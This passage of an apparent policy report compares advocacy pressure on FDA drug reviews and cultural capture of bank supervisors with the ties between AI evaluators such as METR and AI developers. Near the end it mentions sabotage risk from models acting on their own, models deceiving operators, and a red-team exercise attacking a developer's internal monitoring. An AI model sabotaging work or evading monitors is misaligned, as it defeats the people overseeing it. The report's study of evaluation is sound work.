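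Two days after the approval, Sprout sold the drug for $1 billion. The Even the Score campaign soon went quiet, and by May 2016 doctors were writing only about 1,000 prescriptions a month. The alcohol warning and the pharmacy certification requirement would have held down sales of a better drug too, though the critics take the low sales as proof that the demand never existed. The FDA has stood by its decision, and in December 2025 it extended the approval to postmenopausal women up to 65 (Perrone, 2025, *Female libido pill gets expanded approval for menopause by FDA*).

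*Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (2022) uses the case to argue that companies can co-opt schemes that involve citizens in science. An AI regulator that invites public comment on a model should expect the developer to help choose who comments.

### Eteplirsen and the families

Nobody disputed the need for a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys the muscles of boys who can't make enough of the protein dystrophin, and most of them die young. No approved treatment existed in April 2016, when a panel met to consider eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The slides FDA staff showed that day, *Eteplirsen for treatment of Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Woodcock and Dunn, 2016), describe the agency as "highly sensitive to urgency of situation."

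The evidence was thin because the main study compared only 12 treated boys with untreated boys from earlier years, so any difference might have come from better care or the families' determination. Sarepta could also seek accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The measure was dystrophin, and later data showed that it rose by an average of 0.3% of the normal level, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, thought patients would need 10% or more.

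Fortune (2016) reported that the panel heard 52 speakers, nearly all of whom asked it to support the drug. "FDA, please don't let me die early!" said one young patient. After 12 hours, the panel voted 7–3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval, according to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory professionals. Before voting, members had asked whether the patients' testimony should count in a vote about the studies. Pink Sheet's *Patients Can't Rescue Sarepta's Eteplirsen* attributes the result to members' doubts about the main study's design. One changed vote would have reversed the second result, so the testimony may well have persuaded some members, but too few to change the outcome.

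The FDA's own scientists were firmer. RAPS reported that the agency's neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology teams all concluded that Sarepta had not shown the drug worked at the dose studied. Unger wrote in FDA's *Scientific Appeal* that the head of the Office of New Drugs also supported rejection. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them all and granted accelerated approval that September. She rejected Unger's 10% minimum and argued that the drug clearly raised dystrophin in some patients.

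Unger appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, and complained about Woodcock's conduct as well as the science. Woodcock had held six to 12 meetings with patient groups very early in the review, according to BioPharma Dive, and senior staff thought her involvement had chilled scientific debate. She had also said she worried that a rejection might threaten Sarepta's finances. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports that Califf deferred to her judgment and accepted her statement that she had based the decision on science.

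The meetings don't show that the families changed Woodcock's mind. She may have believed from the start that the law allowed approval on such evidence, and a drug centre's director is supposed to listen to patients. But Woodcock, who approved the drug, had heard the families' case for months, while the panel heard it for a day.

Patients still don't know how much eteplirsen helps. The FDA required Sarepta to test whether higher doses work better, but not whether the drug slows the disease, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA later approved two similar Sarepta drugs on the same kind of evidence, and they missed the main goal of the trial meant to confirm their benefit. Sarepta's four Duchenne treatments nevertheless brought in nearly $2 billion in 2024. The company has asked the FDA to convert the two similar drugs' approvals to full approvals, and the agency expects to decide by February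 28, 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026).

### Aducanumab and the joint review

Aducanumab's supporters appealed on behalf of even more patients. About six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA had approved no new kind of drug for it since 2003. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest patient organisation in the field, campaigned for approval.

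Biogen had run two nearly identical trials of the drug, which clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After adding data that had arrived in the meantime, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. In the other trial, the high dose had not slowed decline. About a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, mostly without symptoms.

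FDA officials then worked with Biogen for months on how to analyse the conflicting results. They wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, the practice Lurie has criticised for hiding disagreements. The document presented the successful trial as strong evidence, though an FDA statistician dissented in an appendix. Billy Dunn, whose neurology division had opposed eteplirsen, now led the office that argued for aducanumab.

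In November 2020, ten panel members voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, none voted for it, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later. It used accelerated approval, on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, although it had not asked the panel to vote on that argument. Three panel members resigned in protest.

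Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and published their findings in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. Forrest and colleagues report that the committees described the process as "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had meanwhile limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Few people took it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Lecanemab, a related drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a controlled trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The officials who believed that clearing amyloid would help patients may therefore have been partly right about the biology, but Biogen's two trials had not shown that it would.

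For an AI reviewer, the months of joint work are more relevant than the public campaign. FDA staff who helped work out how a failed trial might have succeeded were then supposed to judge whether that explanation was sound. An evaluator who helps a developer improve its risk report before reviewing it is in a similar position.

### MDMA therapy and the believers

Critics of the application to approve MDMA (ecstasy) worried that belief in the drug had influenced the evidence before any reviewer saw it. The applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, grew out of a nonprofit that had campaigned since the 1980s for the medical use of psychedelic drugs. It asked the FDA to approve MDMA, combined with psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder. Veterans' groups and dozens of members of Congress supported the application, and many cited the number of veteran suicides.

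On paper the results were better than those for the other three drugs. By the end of the second of two main trials, 71% of patients who received MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48% of those who received the same therapy with a placebo. But the effects of MDMA are so noticeable that nearly everyone who took it knew, and most of those on the placebo could tell as well. Patients hoping for a breakthrough may report feeling better simply because they realise they received the drug, or worse because they realise they didn't.

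The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses new treatments, reviewed the trials in 2024. People it interviewed said that many of the therapists and patients came from a community that already believed in psychedelics. Some said that therapists had encouraged favourable reports and discouraged patients from reporting harms. About four in ten participants had taken MDMA before. This makes the size of the benefit uncertain, though it doesn't show that the treatment fails. Enrolling more patients of the same kind would not resolve the uncertainty.

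In June 2024 the panel voted 9–2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA rejected the application that August and asked for another large trial. Days later *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers about earlier trials because of unethical conduct at one site. Lykos cut about three-quarters of its staff and later changed its name to Resilient Pharmaceuticals.

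Supporters replied that nobody can hide the effects of a psychedelic from the person taking it, so requiring perfect blinding would rule out the whole class of drugs. This is a fair point, but the FDA could still have learned more from independent therapists and better records of side effects. The same concern applies to AI risk reports. If a developer's own staff design the tests, run them and rate the answers, their faith in the company may shape the results, even if the outsider who later reads them has an open mind.

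### Which level of the review gave way

| Drug | Panel's vote | FDA staff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flibanserin (2015) | 18–6 in favour | Responsible division supported approval | Approved, with restrictions |
| Eteplirsen (2016) | 7–6 against accelerated approval | Review teams opposed approval | Approved by the drug centre's director |
| Aducanumab (2020–2021) | 10–0 against, one uncertain | Divided | Approved |
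| MDMA therapy (2024) | 10–1 against | Raised doubts about the trials | Rejected |

The panels resisted in three of the four cases, but the agency's leaders approved the drug anyway in two of those three. A study of panel votes alone would have missed these approvals.

This pattern is unusual. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA approved only eight of 66 new drugs within a year of a negative vote. It approved more later, but the median time between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, which leaves time for new evidence. Eteplirsen was approved about five months after its negative vote, and aducanumab about seven. These cases are famous because they are exceptions, and the many in which the leaders also resisted get less attention.

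Leaders may be easier to sway than panel members, whose involvement is brief, because leaders meet patient groups and companies repeatedly, answer to Congress, and bear the blame when people die waiting. But leaders must weigh need and law as well as statistics, so approving a drug against scientific advice can be a legitimate choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

Research on outside pressure gives some support to the first explanation. Forrest and colleagues describe a study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who found that between 1977 and 2000 the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage. But this doesn't show that the FDA was more lenient with those drugs. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of possible influences on approvals other than clinical evidence, and none tested whether congressional lobbying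 changes a decision.

Europe offers a rough comparison, since its medicines agency refused both eteplirsen and aducanumab. In 2012 interviews about cancer drugs, 13 senior regulators from the FDA and the European agency described the FDA as more willing to take risks for faster access and more receptive to patients. The Europeans were more sceptical of public hearings and patient advocacy. The two agencies also disagree about which measures of benefit count, so advocacy can't fully explain their different decisions.

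The FDA now consults panels much less often. Forrest and colleagues cite a finding that panels reviewed 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 but 6% in 2021, and Rand said in late 2025 that the current administration had cancelled nearly all panel meetings. If panels resist a moving story better than the rest of the system does, the FDA is losing some of its protection. The panels' record may look better than it should, though, because the FDA chooses which drugs to send them.

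### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can put reviewers under time pressure, as a moral cause can. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to finish its reviews by set dates. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials said the data contained errors and disputed the conclusion, and the researchers published a correction.

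The better evidence is therefore a larger study that Carpenter and other colleagues published in 2012, covering drugs submitted from 1950 to 2008. As Forrest and colleagues summarise it, approvals clustered just before deadlines, especially after the 1992 law. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need a black-box warning (the FDA's most serious kind), to prompt a safety alert, or to leave the market for safety reasons.

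The most obvious explanation is that reviewers cut corners as the deadline approached. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review, and so reach the deadline with more problems to begin with. Carpenter's team controlled for factors such as the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but an observer can't fully measure a reviewer's doubts about a drug. If haste was to blame, the deadline could have affected reviewers whether or not they believed in the drug. An AI reviewer who thinks a developer's mission is nonsense could likewise do worse work because a launch date is a week away.

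An agency can also meet an urgent need by hiring more staff, which can speed up reviews without the agency having to accept weaker evidence. An earlier study by Carpenter and colleagues found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. They concluded that the extra staff, rather than the industry's fees as such, had sped up reviews.

### What patients know

Patients can often say better than anyone how much risk is worth taking. A statistician can estimate how often a drug causes fainting, but can't say how bad fainting twice a year is compared with losing a marriage. Patients also notice things that trials don't measure. Julia Heiman of the Kinsey Institute, a member of the flibanserin panel, told the other members that "even modest results can make a lot of difference" at certain points in a patient's illness.

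Patients and their families are much less reliable on whether a drug caused an improvement than on what a chance of improvement is worth to them. Suppose a panel member thinks a drug has a 20% chance of working, and a mother tells her that even so small a chance would be worth weekly infusions. The panel member can reasonably accept more uncertainty as a result. But if the testimony raises her estimate to 50%, she is treating it as evidence that the drug works, which should come from a trial. One exception is a disease that always gets worse, where a single clear recovery is real evidence, though the panel still needs to know how many other patients took the drug and did not recover.

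The patients who speak at hearings are also a poor sample of those who have taken the drug. In early flibanserin trials, almost 15% of the women taking the drug dropped out because of side effects, according to Moynihan. A hearing where 99% of the patients who have tried a drug want it approved can't represent a group like that. The Mass General Brigham researchers want the FDA to seek a broader range of speakers and make disclosure mandatory, which seems better than hearing fewer patients.

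The argument that delay kills is sound but incomplete. AIDS activists made it in the 1980s, when patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish, and the FDA created accelerated approval partly in response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it works and cause 100 deaths a year if it doesn't. If it has an even chance of working, delaying approval by a year leads to 450 more deaths on average (half of 1,000, less half of 100). If it has only a 5% chance, approving it a year early leads to 45 more deaths on average. Urgency increases the expected gain or loss from early approval, but reviewers still need to know the odds to tell which to expect, however strong the plea.

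Early approval can also make it harder to learn how likely a drug is to work. Once families can get the drug from a doctor, few will enrol in a trial that might give their son a placebo, and the company has less reason to run one. Sarepta's drugs have been on sale for years without clear evidence of whether they work. A regulator who grants early access on compassionate grounds should therefore decide in advance what the company must prove, and by when.

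### How an AI review differs

The people who ask for a drug to be approved usually bear its risks. A woman who takes flibanserin may faint, so her willingness to accept that risk counts for a great deal. An AI company's customers can't accept the risk of an engineered pandemic on everyone else's behalf. Their accounts of what a model does for them are evidence about its benefits, but not about how much risk other people should accept.

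AI companies also make most release decisions themselves. The FDA's leaders overruled their advisers on eteplirsen and aducanumab, but they did so in public, after a recorded vote, and Congress later obtained the emails about aducanumab. An outside evaluator who objects to a model faces executives who wrote the mission narrative and stand to profit from the release, and there is often no recorded vote. If the pattern from these two drugs carries over, training evaluators to resist the narrative would not be enough, because whoever makes the final decision most needs protection from it.

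The largest difference from AI safety review is that a drug panel can fall back on controlled trials. Everyone in the flibanserin dispute accepted roughly the same figure, at most one extra satisfying sexual event a month, and argued about whether that benefit was worth having. The eteplirsen panel could point to the missing control group, and the MDMA panel could point to patients who knew what they had taken. In each case the members knew what good evidence would have looked like, so they still had a standard to judge the drug by after hours of moving testimony.

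AI reviewers can get evidence from controlled trials for only a few questions. A researcher can randomly give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare how far they get with a laboratory task. No comparable trial can show how often a model will act against its operators after release, or how many deaths that would cause. A drug panel that refused a treatment for dying children had a standard of evidence to cite. Without such a standard, an AI reviewer may find it harder to refuse a company that promises to cure those children.

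## Shared identity and social ties between reviewers and developers

Janet Woodcock met with families of boys with Duchenne for months before she approved eteplirsen. Bank supervisors meet bankers every working day, often in the bank's offices. Since the 2008 financial crisis, researchers have studied whether this contact makes supervisors lenient. Their findings are relevant to AI because Amodei cites embedded bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators.

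In the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators gave the banks much of what they wanted. For example, they relaxed the capital rules for complex securities and let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had. Older theories of regulatory capture explain such decisions by money: a regulator goes easy on an industry because it funds her agency or may hire her later. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thinks this explanation is incomplete, since many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets were good for the public. He attributes this belief partly to cultural capture, in which a regulator adopts the industry's view through shared identity, status and social ties, without any bribe or other material reward.

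### How cultural capture works

People trust and favour members of their own group, even when chance decided who belongs to it. Trainee officers whom the Swiss army had randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees. A regulator also has to decide, perhaps without noticing, which group she belongs to. If she sees herself as a guardian of efficient markets, she will be more open to a banker's argument than if she sees herself as a defender of ordinary customers, although in both cases she may want those customers to be better off. Kwak describes how staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010, and a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person worked for the bank's regular regulator, which kept a team on site, and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

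Status works differently, because people defer to those they admire and copy their opinions, even on subjects where those people have no special knowledge. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money, although the labels were effectively random. Before the financial crisis, bankers were rich and celebrated, and Nobel laureates had developed some of the theories they relied on. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists supported. Choosing the theory might have been sensible, but it also let her feel that she belonged among the clever people.

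The third mechanism is ordinary social pressure. People care what their regular contacts think of them and find it harder to hurt those contacts. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman described the effect after a friendly meeting with Treasury officials, where the only material benefit he received was cookies. He left with more sympathy for his hosts and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little." Consumer groups could in principle build such relationships too, but they rarely have the staff to visit a regulator month after month. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said large institutions and corporations probably accounted for more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months.

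Agreement with an industry is not suspect in itself. Kwak regards argument and evidence as legitimate ways to persuade a regulator, and uses "cultural capture" only for influence that comes from the nature of the contact rather than from what anyone said. A bank has honestly persuaded a regulator if its data would have convinced her just as well coming from a consumer group, but not if the data convinced her because the bank's lawyer went to her law school.

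In practice, social ties mostly make it easier to accept beliefs that also have respectable reasons to support them. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that social ties determined an outcome. He also gives other reasons for the deregulation of those years, including academic theories and presidents who appointed officials who already favoured it.

He expects the risk of cultural capture to be greatest when regulators resemble the people they regulate and mix with them socially, when the industry has high status, when the issues are technical, and when the industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify. AI meets all of these conditions, and the mission narrative supplies the social purpose. A regulator may well feel that she belongs to an effort to get humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence, which she would not easily feel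 about a bank's campaign for higher late fees. Such a belief is also harder to undo than the effect of a bribe, because a bribed regulator would switch sides for a better offer, whereas one who holds a view partly because people she admires hold it would not change it for money and may not know why she finds it convincing.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure the first of these mechanisms. They sent an anonymous survey to supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both of them worked, and at the country's financial markets conduct regulator. They analyzed responses from 254 supervisors, who had previously worked in the financial industry for an average of 4.9 years.

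The survey measured identification with finance through statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult." The average score was 3.2 out of 7, so most supervisors did not identify strongly with the sector. They identified more with their own profession, with an average of 4.5. To measure performance, supervisors were asked how their boss would rate them on statements about carrying out their duties. The average was 6.1 out of 7.

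Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it slightly more. The simple correlation between this identification and self-rated performance was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A clear effect appears only when comparing supervisors who are equally attached to their own profession. The raw figures could have masked this effect because people who identify with one group tend to identify with others too, and those most attached to supervision rated their own work highly. After adjusting for attachment to supervision, a supervisor whose attachment to finance was one standard deviation stronger rated her performance 0.17 standard deviations lower, or about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale.

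A strong professional identity seemed to protect supervisors. The same difference in attachment to finance was associated with performance about 0.37 standard deviations lower among supervisors with a weak professional identity, but made almost no difference among those with a strong one. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend training courses and professional associations that give supervisors a firmer sense of their role.

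The survey can't show whether any supervisor was lenient with a bank. A supervisor can complete every assigned duty and still be lenient, and a boss who shares the industry's outlook might rate her highly for that leniency. The performance measure also correlated at only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal annual evaluations. And since everyone answered only once, struggling as a supervisor could be what makes people fonder of their old industry, rather than the reverse.

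The effect of time in the job matters for embedded evaluators. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotating staff would help, because they say that time spent as a supervisor did not affect identification with finance. Their regression, however, links longer service to slightly stronger identification (standardised coefficient 0.14, statistically significant). This could mean that daily contact gradually draws supervisors towards the industry, or that those who identified with it more stayed longer in the job. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly from their first week to find out which.

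### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of Wall Street's largest banks and has long stationed examiners inside them. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, a former Goldman Sachs economist, asked David Beim to find out why its supervisors had failed to act on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia and a former banker.

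Beim and his team interviewed the New York Fed's own staff and delivered a confidential report that year. Employees described a workplace where people feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus watered down warnings. They also thought examiners deferred too much to the banks. One said that within three weeks on the job, they had seen the capture set in. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire outspoken experts and encourage them to disagree.

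Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at large banks, was one of the experts the New York Fed then hired. She joined its team at Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011 and soon began secretly recording meetings, about 46 hours in all. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings.

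Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander meet its capital requirements through a deal. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official stationed at Goldman, told colleagues he thought the deal was legal but shady. He planned to press Goldman about it, but at the meeting he asked his question mildly. Afterwards, one examiner worried that a tougher approach might discourage Goldman from sharing such information in future.

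Segarra concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superiors held that Goldman did have a policy, even if a flawed one, and pressed her to change her finding. She refused and soon lost her job. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her claim, so no court decided who was right about Goldman.

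The recordings come from one employee at one bank, and journalists chose the excerpts, but they show examiners holding back from a confrontation, as Beim's interviewees had described. Cultural capture is only one possible reason. Staff may have been afraid of their bosses, which was Beim's other main finding. They also needed information that Goldman could have been slower to hand over, which gave them a practical reason to be polite, whatever they thought of bankers.

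The New York Fed's examiners worried about losing Goldman's cooperation even though the Fed had legal powers over the bank. Embedded AI evaluators have more reason to worry, because they have only the company's permission to be there. Amodei's precedent supports the claim that outsiders can work inside a company and see what it sees, but the New York Fed's experience gives much less reason to expect them to challenge the company.

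Many people in finance think the charge of regulatory capture is exaggerated. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had consultants interview senior regulators, chief executives, lawyers, and compliance and risk officers in North America, Britain and Asia. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser, 2016) reports that most did not believe capture was a persistent or harmful feature of regulation, and that they offered few examples of it. Those in the United States saw pressure from Congress as a bigger problem than direct pressure from the industry. Most interviewees agreed that personal relationships mattered, but said that good arguments did too and that more contact generally led to better regulation.

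The consultants promised anonymity, which gave the interviewees less reason to hide what they knew, but the interviewees still belonged to the two groups that would look worst if capture were common. A defender of Kwak's theory could not prove capture by replying that captured people do not notice it, because that reply would dismiss any denial, honest or not. A more useful objection is that the interviewees had seen only what happened with the ties in place, so they could not know what a regulator without those ties would have decided. Cherry and Dannhauser accepted the case for close contact but recommended that regulators and firms keep audio or video recordings of their dealings as part of the public record.

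### The ties between AI evaluators and AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both expertise and independence among what evaluators need, but the field is so small that the people with the most expertise often have the closest ties to developers.

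METR disclosed in one report that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies," and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in a critical newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* An evaluator at Constellation may meet a developer's employees over lunch before signing any contract to work inside the developer's offices.

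People also change jobs within this circle. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation project before becoming a separate organisation in 2023. He later worked on AI safety for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. A METR spokesperson said that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that she was investigating her husband's organisation, but the mechanisms Kwak describes do not depend on a board seat, and the couple had belonged to the same professional circle as OpenAI's staff for years.

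The financial ties are less direct. METR says that it has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses substantial free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of leading developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include general foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and funds with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat to humanity's survival. One of METR's listed supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

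A donor like Tallinn may well want a harsh review, since he gives money to reduce the danger from AI. The tie still matters because the same donors have supported conferences, fellowships and research centres where future evaluators and future Anthropic employees got to know one another. A rule about who may pay for a review does not address friendships that began there.

### What the critics say

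Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps such links among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Page Hedley, for example, runs the member organisation Guidelight. He was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the evaluators.

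His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), discusses AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. He argues that the standard is lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from worrying whether the company will invite her back.

Bak-Coleman's map is good evidence that the public has grounds for doubt, and he says perception and legitimacy are a large part of his point. It is weaker evidence that anyone's judgment has changed, because it contains no verdicts to compare. Almost any small field would also look densely connected if mapped this way.

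Gyges compares METR with financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under such a rule. He also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. These two objections would apply even if nobody at METR had friends at Anthropic, and they may be more serious.

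Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. These complaints point to opposite mistakes. A reviewer with friends at Anthropic might be too kind to it, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might be too harsh. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models instead. This would solve the problem of friendship, but the reviewers would gain if the product failed.

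### Scarce expertise and shared worry

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluate its models. FDA panels lost expertise after the 2007 law on conflicts of interest, which gives this reply some support. Scarcity explains why evaluators have ties to developers, but it doesn't show that those ties are harmless. Time and money can also partly relieve the scarcity, since an organisation that can raise $71 million in six months can afford to train some people who have never worked at an AI company or lived among its staff.

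Supporters of the evaluators can also argue that people who share a worry about AI may be harsher judges than people outside the field. Kwak offers a parallel in the US Environmental Protection Agency, which observers often cite as an agency that industry has not captured. People who apply to work there usually want to protect the environment, and that identity sets them against polluters. The Dutch survey also supports this argument, since a strong professional identity seemed to cancel the effect of identifying with finance. METR describes its purpose as helping the world to "avoid catastrophic mistakes," and in May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

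Anthropic differs from banks and oil companies in telling its evaluators that it exists to make AI safe. Banks do not tell their supervisors that they exist to prevent bank failures, and oil companies rarely recruit people by promising to protect the environment. An evaluator who considers herself a member of the AI safety community may therefore see Anthropic as part of her own group. Her worry about AI could make her strict about dangers that Anthropic itself describes, such as a model that deceives its operators. It could also make her too ready to accept that a less careful rival would do worse, because many people she respects chose their jobs on that assumption. In the approval threshold, she might put the probability of harm p higher than someone outside that community would, and the added harm H lower. A review that finds fault with a company's evidence is reassuring about the reviewer's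 estimate of p but gives little information about her estimate of H.

### Telling shared belief from capture

An evaluator who agrees with a developer may have been captured or may have reached the same view independently. The agreement looks the same in her report either way, but other observable evidence should differ between the two cases.

| What someone could observe | If she honestly shares the view | If she is captured |
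|---|---|---|
| The same argument comes from a developer she has no ties to | She judges it the same way | She judges it more strictly |
| Equally skilled reviewers without ties see the same documents and notes | They reach similar verdicts | They are stricter |
| She gives one verdict in private and signs another that the developer will read | The two match | The signed one is milder |
| Later events expose mistaken approvals | They are about as common for every developer | They are more common for developers she is close to |

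The first comparison follows most closely from Kwak's distinction between what someone says and who says it. A researcher could give evaluators a passage about rivals from an Anthropic risk report, tell half of them that it came from a company they have no connection with, and see whether that half finds it less convincing. The passage's claims should not depend on the developer's track record, because an evaluator could then reasonably trust one company more than another, as a referee may reasonably give some weight to a laureate's name.

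The second would separate the effect of what an evaluator learns inside a company from the effect of coming to like the people there. What she learns over several months may properly change her mind. If that is the cause, her notes should also change the minds of readers outside the company. Those readers need to be as skilled as she is, or they may be stricter only because they missed something. They also need to be free of other ties. For example, Accenture's consultants probably have fewer friends in AI safety than METR's staff do, but their firm sells services built on Claude.

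A difference between reviewers' private verdicts and the ones they sign would reveal social pressure. Reviewers could still be captured if the two matched, because the auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment favoured their clients even in private estimates.

Counting reviewers' mistakes would take years, and the counts would need careful interpretation. An accident may expose a wrongly approved model, but a wrongly refused model is never released, so nothing shows that the refusal was a mistake. Even an unbiased reviewer's known mistakes will therefore mostly favour developers. Only comparing mistakes between developers is informative, and the comparison has to allow for some developers building more dangerous models than others.

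METR's work is a starting point for such comparisons. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR had also published reviews of several Anthropic risk reports before its team received employee-like access. If its later reviews become milder, Anthropic may have improved, METR may have learned something, or its staff may have grown closer to the company. A second group of reviewers who read the same papers but never work in the company's offices would help distinguish these explanations.

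## What outside reviewers of AI companies have concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and publishes the terms it worked under, so its record provides a rough check on whether reviewers merely follow a developer's account. A reviewer who did so would accept the account's conclusions, arguments and choice of evidence every time.

### Agreement about sabotage

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and for some future models. It shared drafts with and without redactions so that METR could compare the public version with the full text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but warned that its own methods would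 not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR (2026) repeated the review in March for Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted report. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, and it again agreed with Anthropic about the risk. METR reviewed both versions of Anthropic's report, dated February 11 and March 3, and explained how its reviews differed.

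If the risk really was low, an independent reviewer and a deferential one would both have said so, which makes the reviews that found fault more informative.

### A survey with a missing answer

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a "no".

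METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had asked whether its models could fully automate research, even though models that only sped research up a great deal could contribute to the same danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 was released. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated some research might not announce it.

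METR then wrote a second review that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to rely on the first. Anyone can read what METR thought before the corrections, which largely avoids the problem with the aducanumab review, where FDA staff judged an argument they had helped to build. However, Anthropic's report depended on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave them out.

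METR could also disagree without doing much harm to anyone. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so the review could embarrass Anthropic but not delay the model's release. Members of an FDA panel know that voting against a drug can harm its sponsor much more.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

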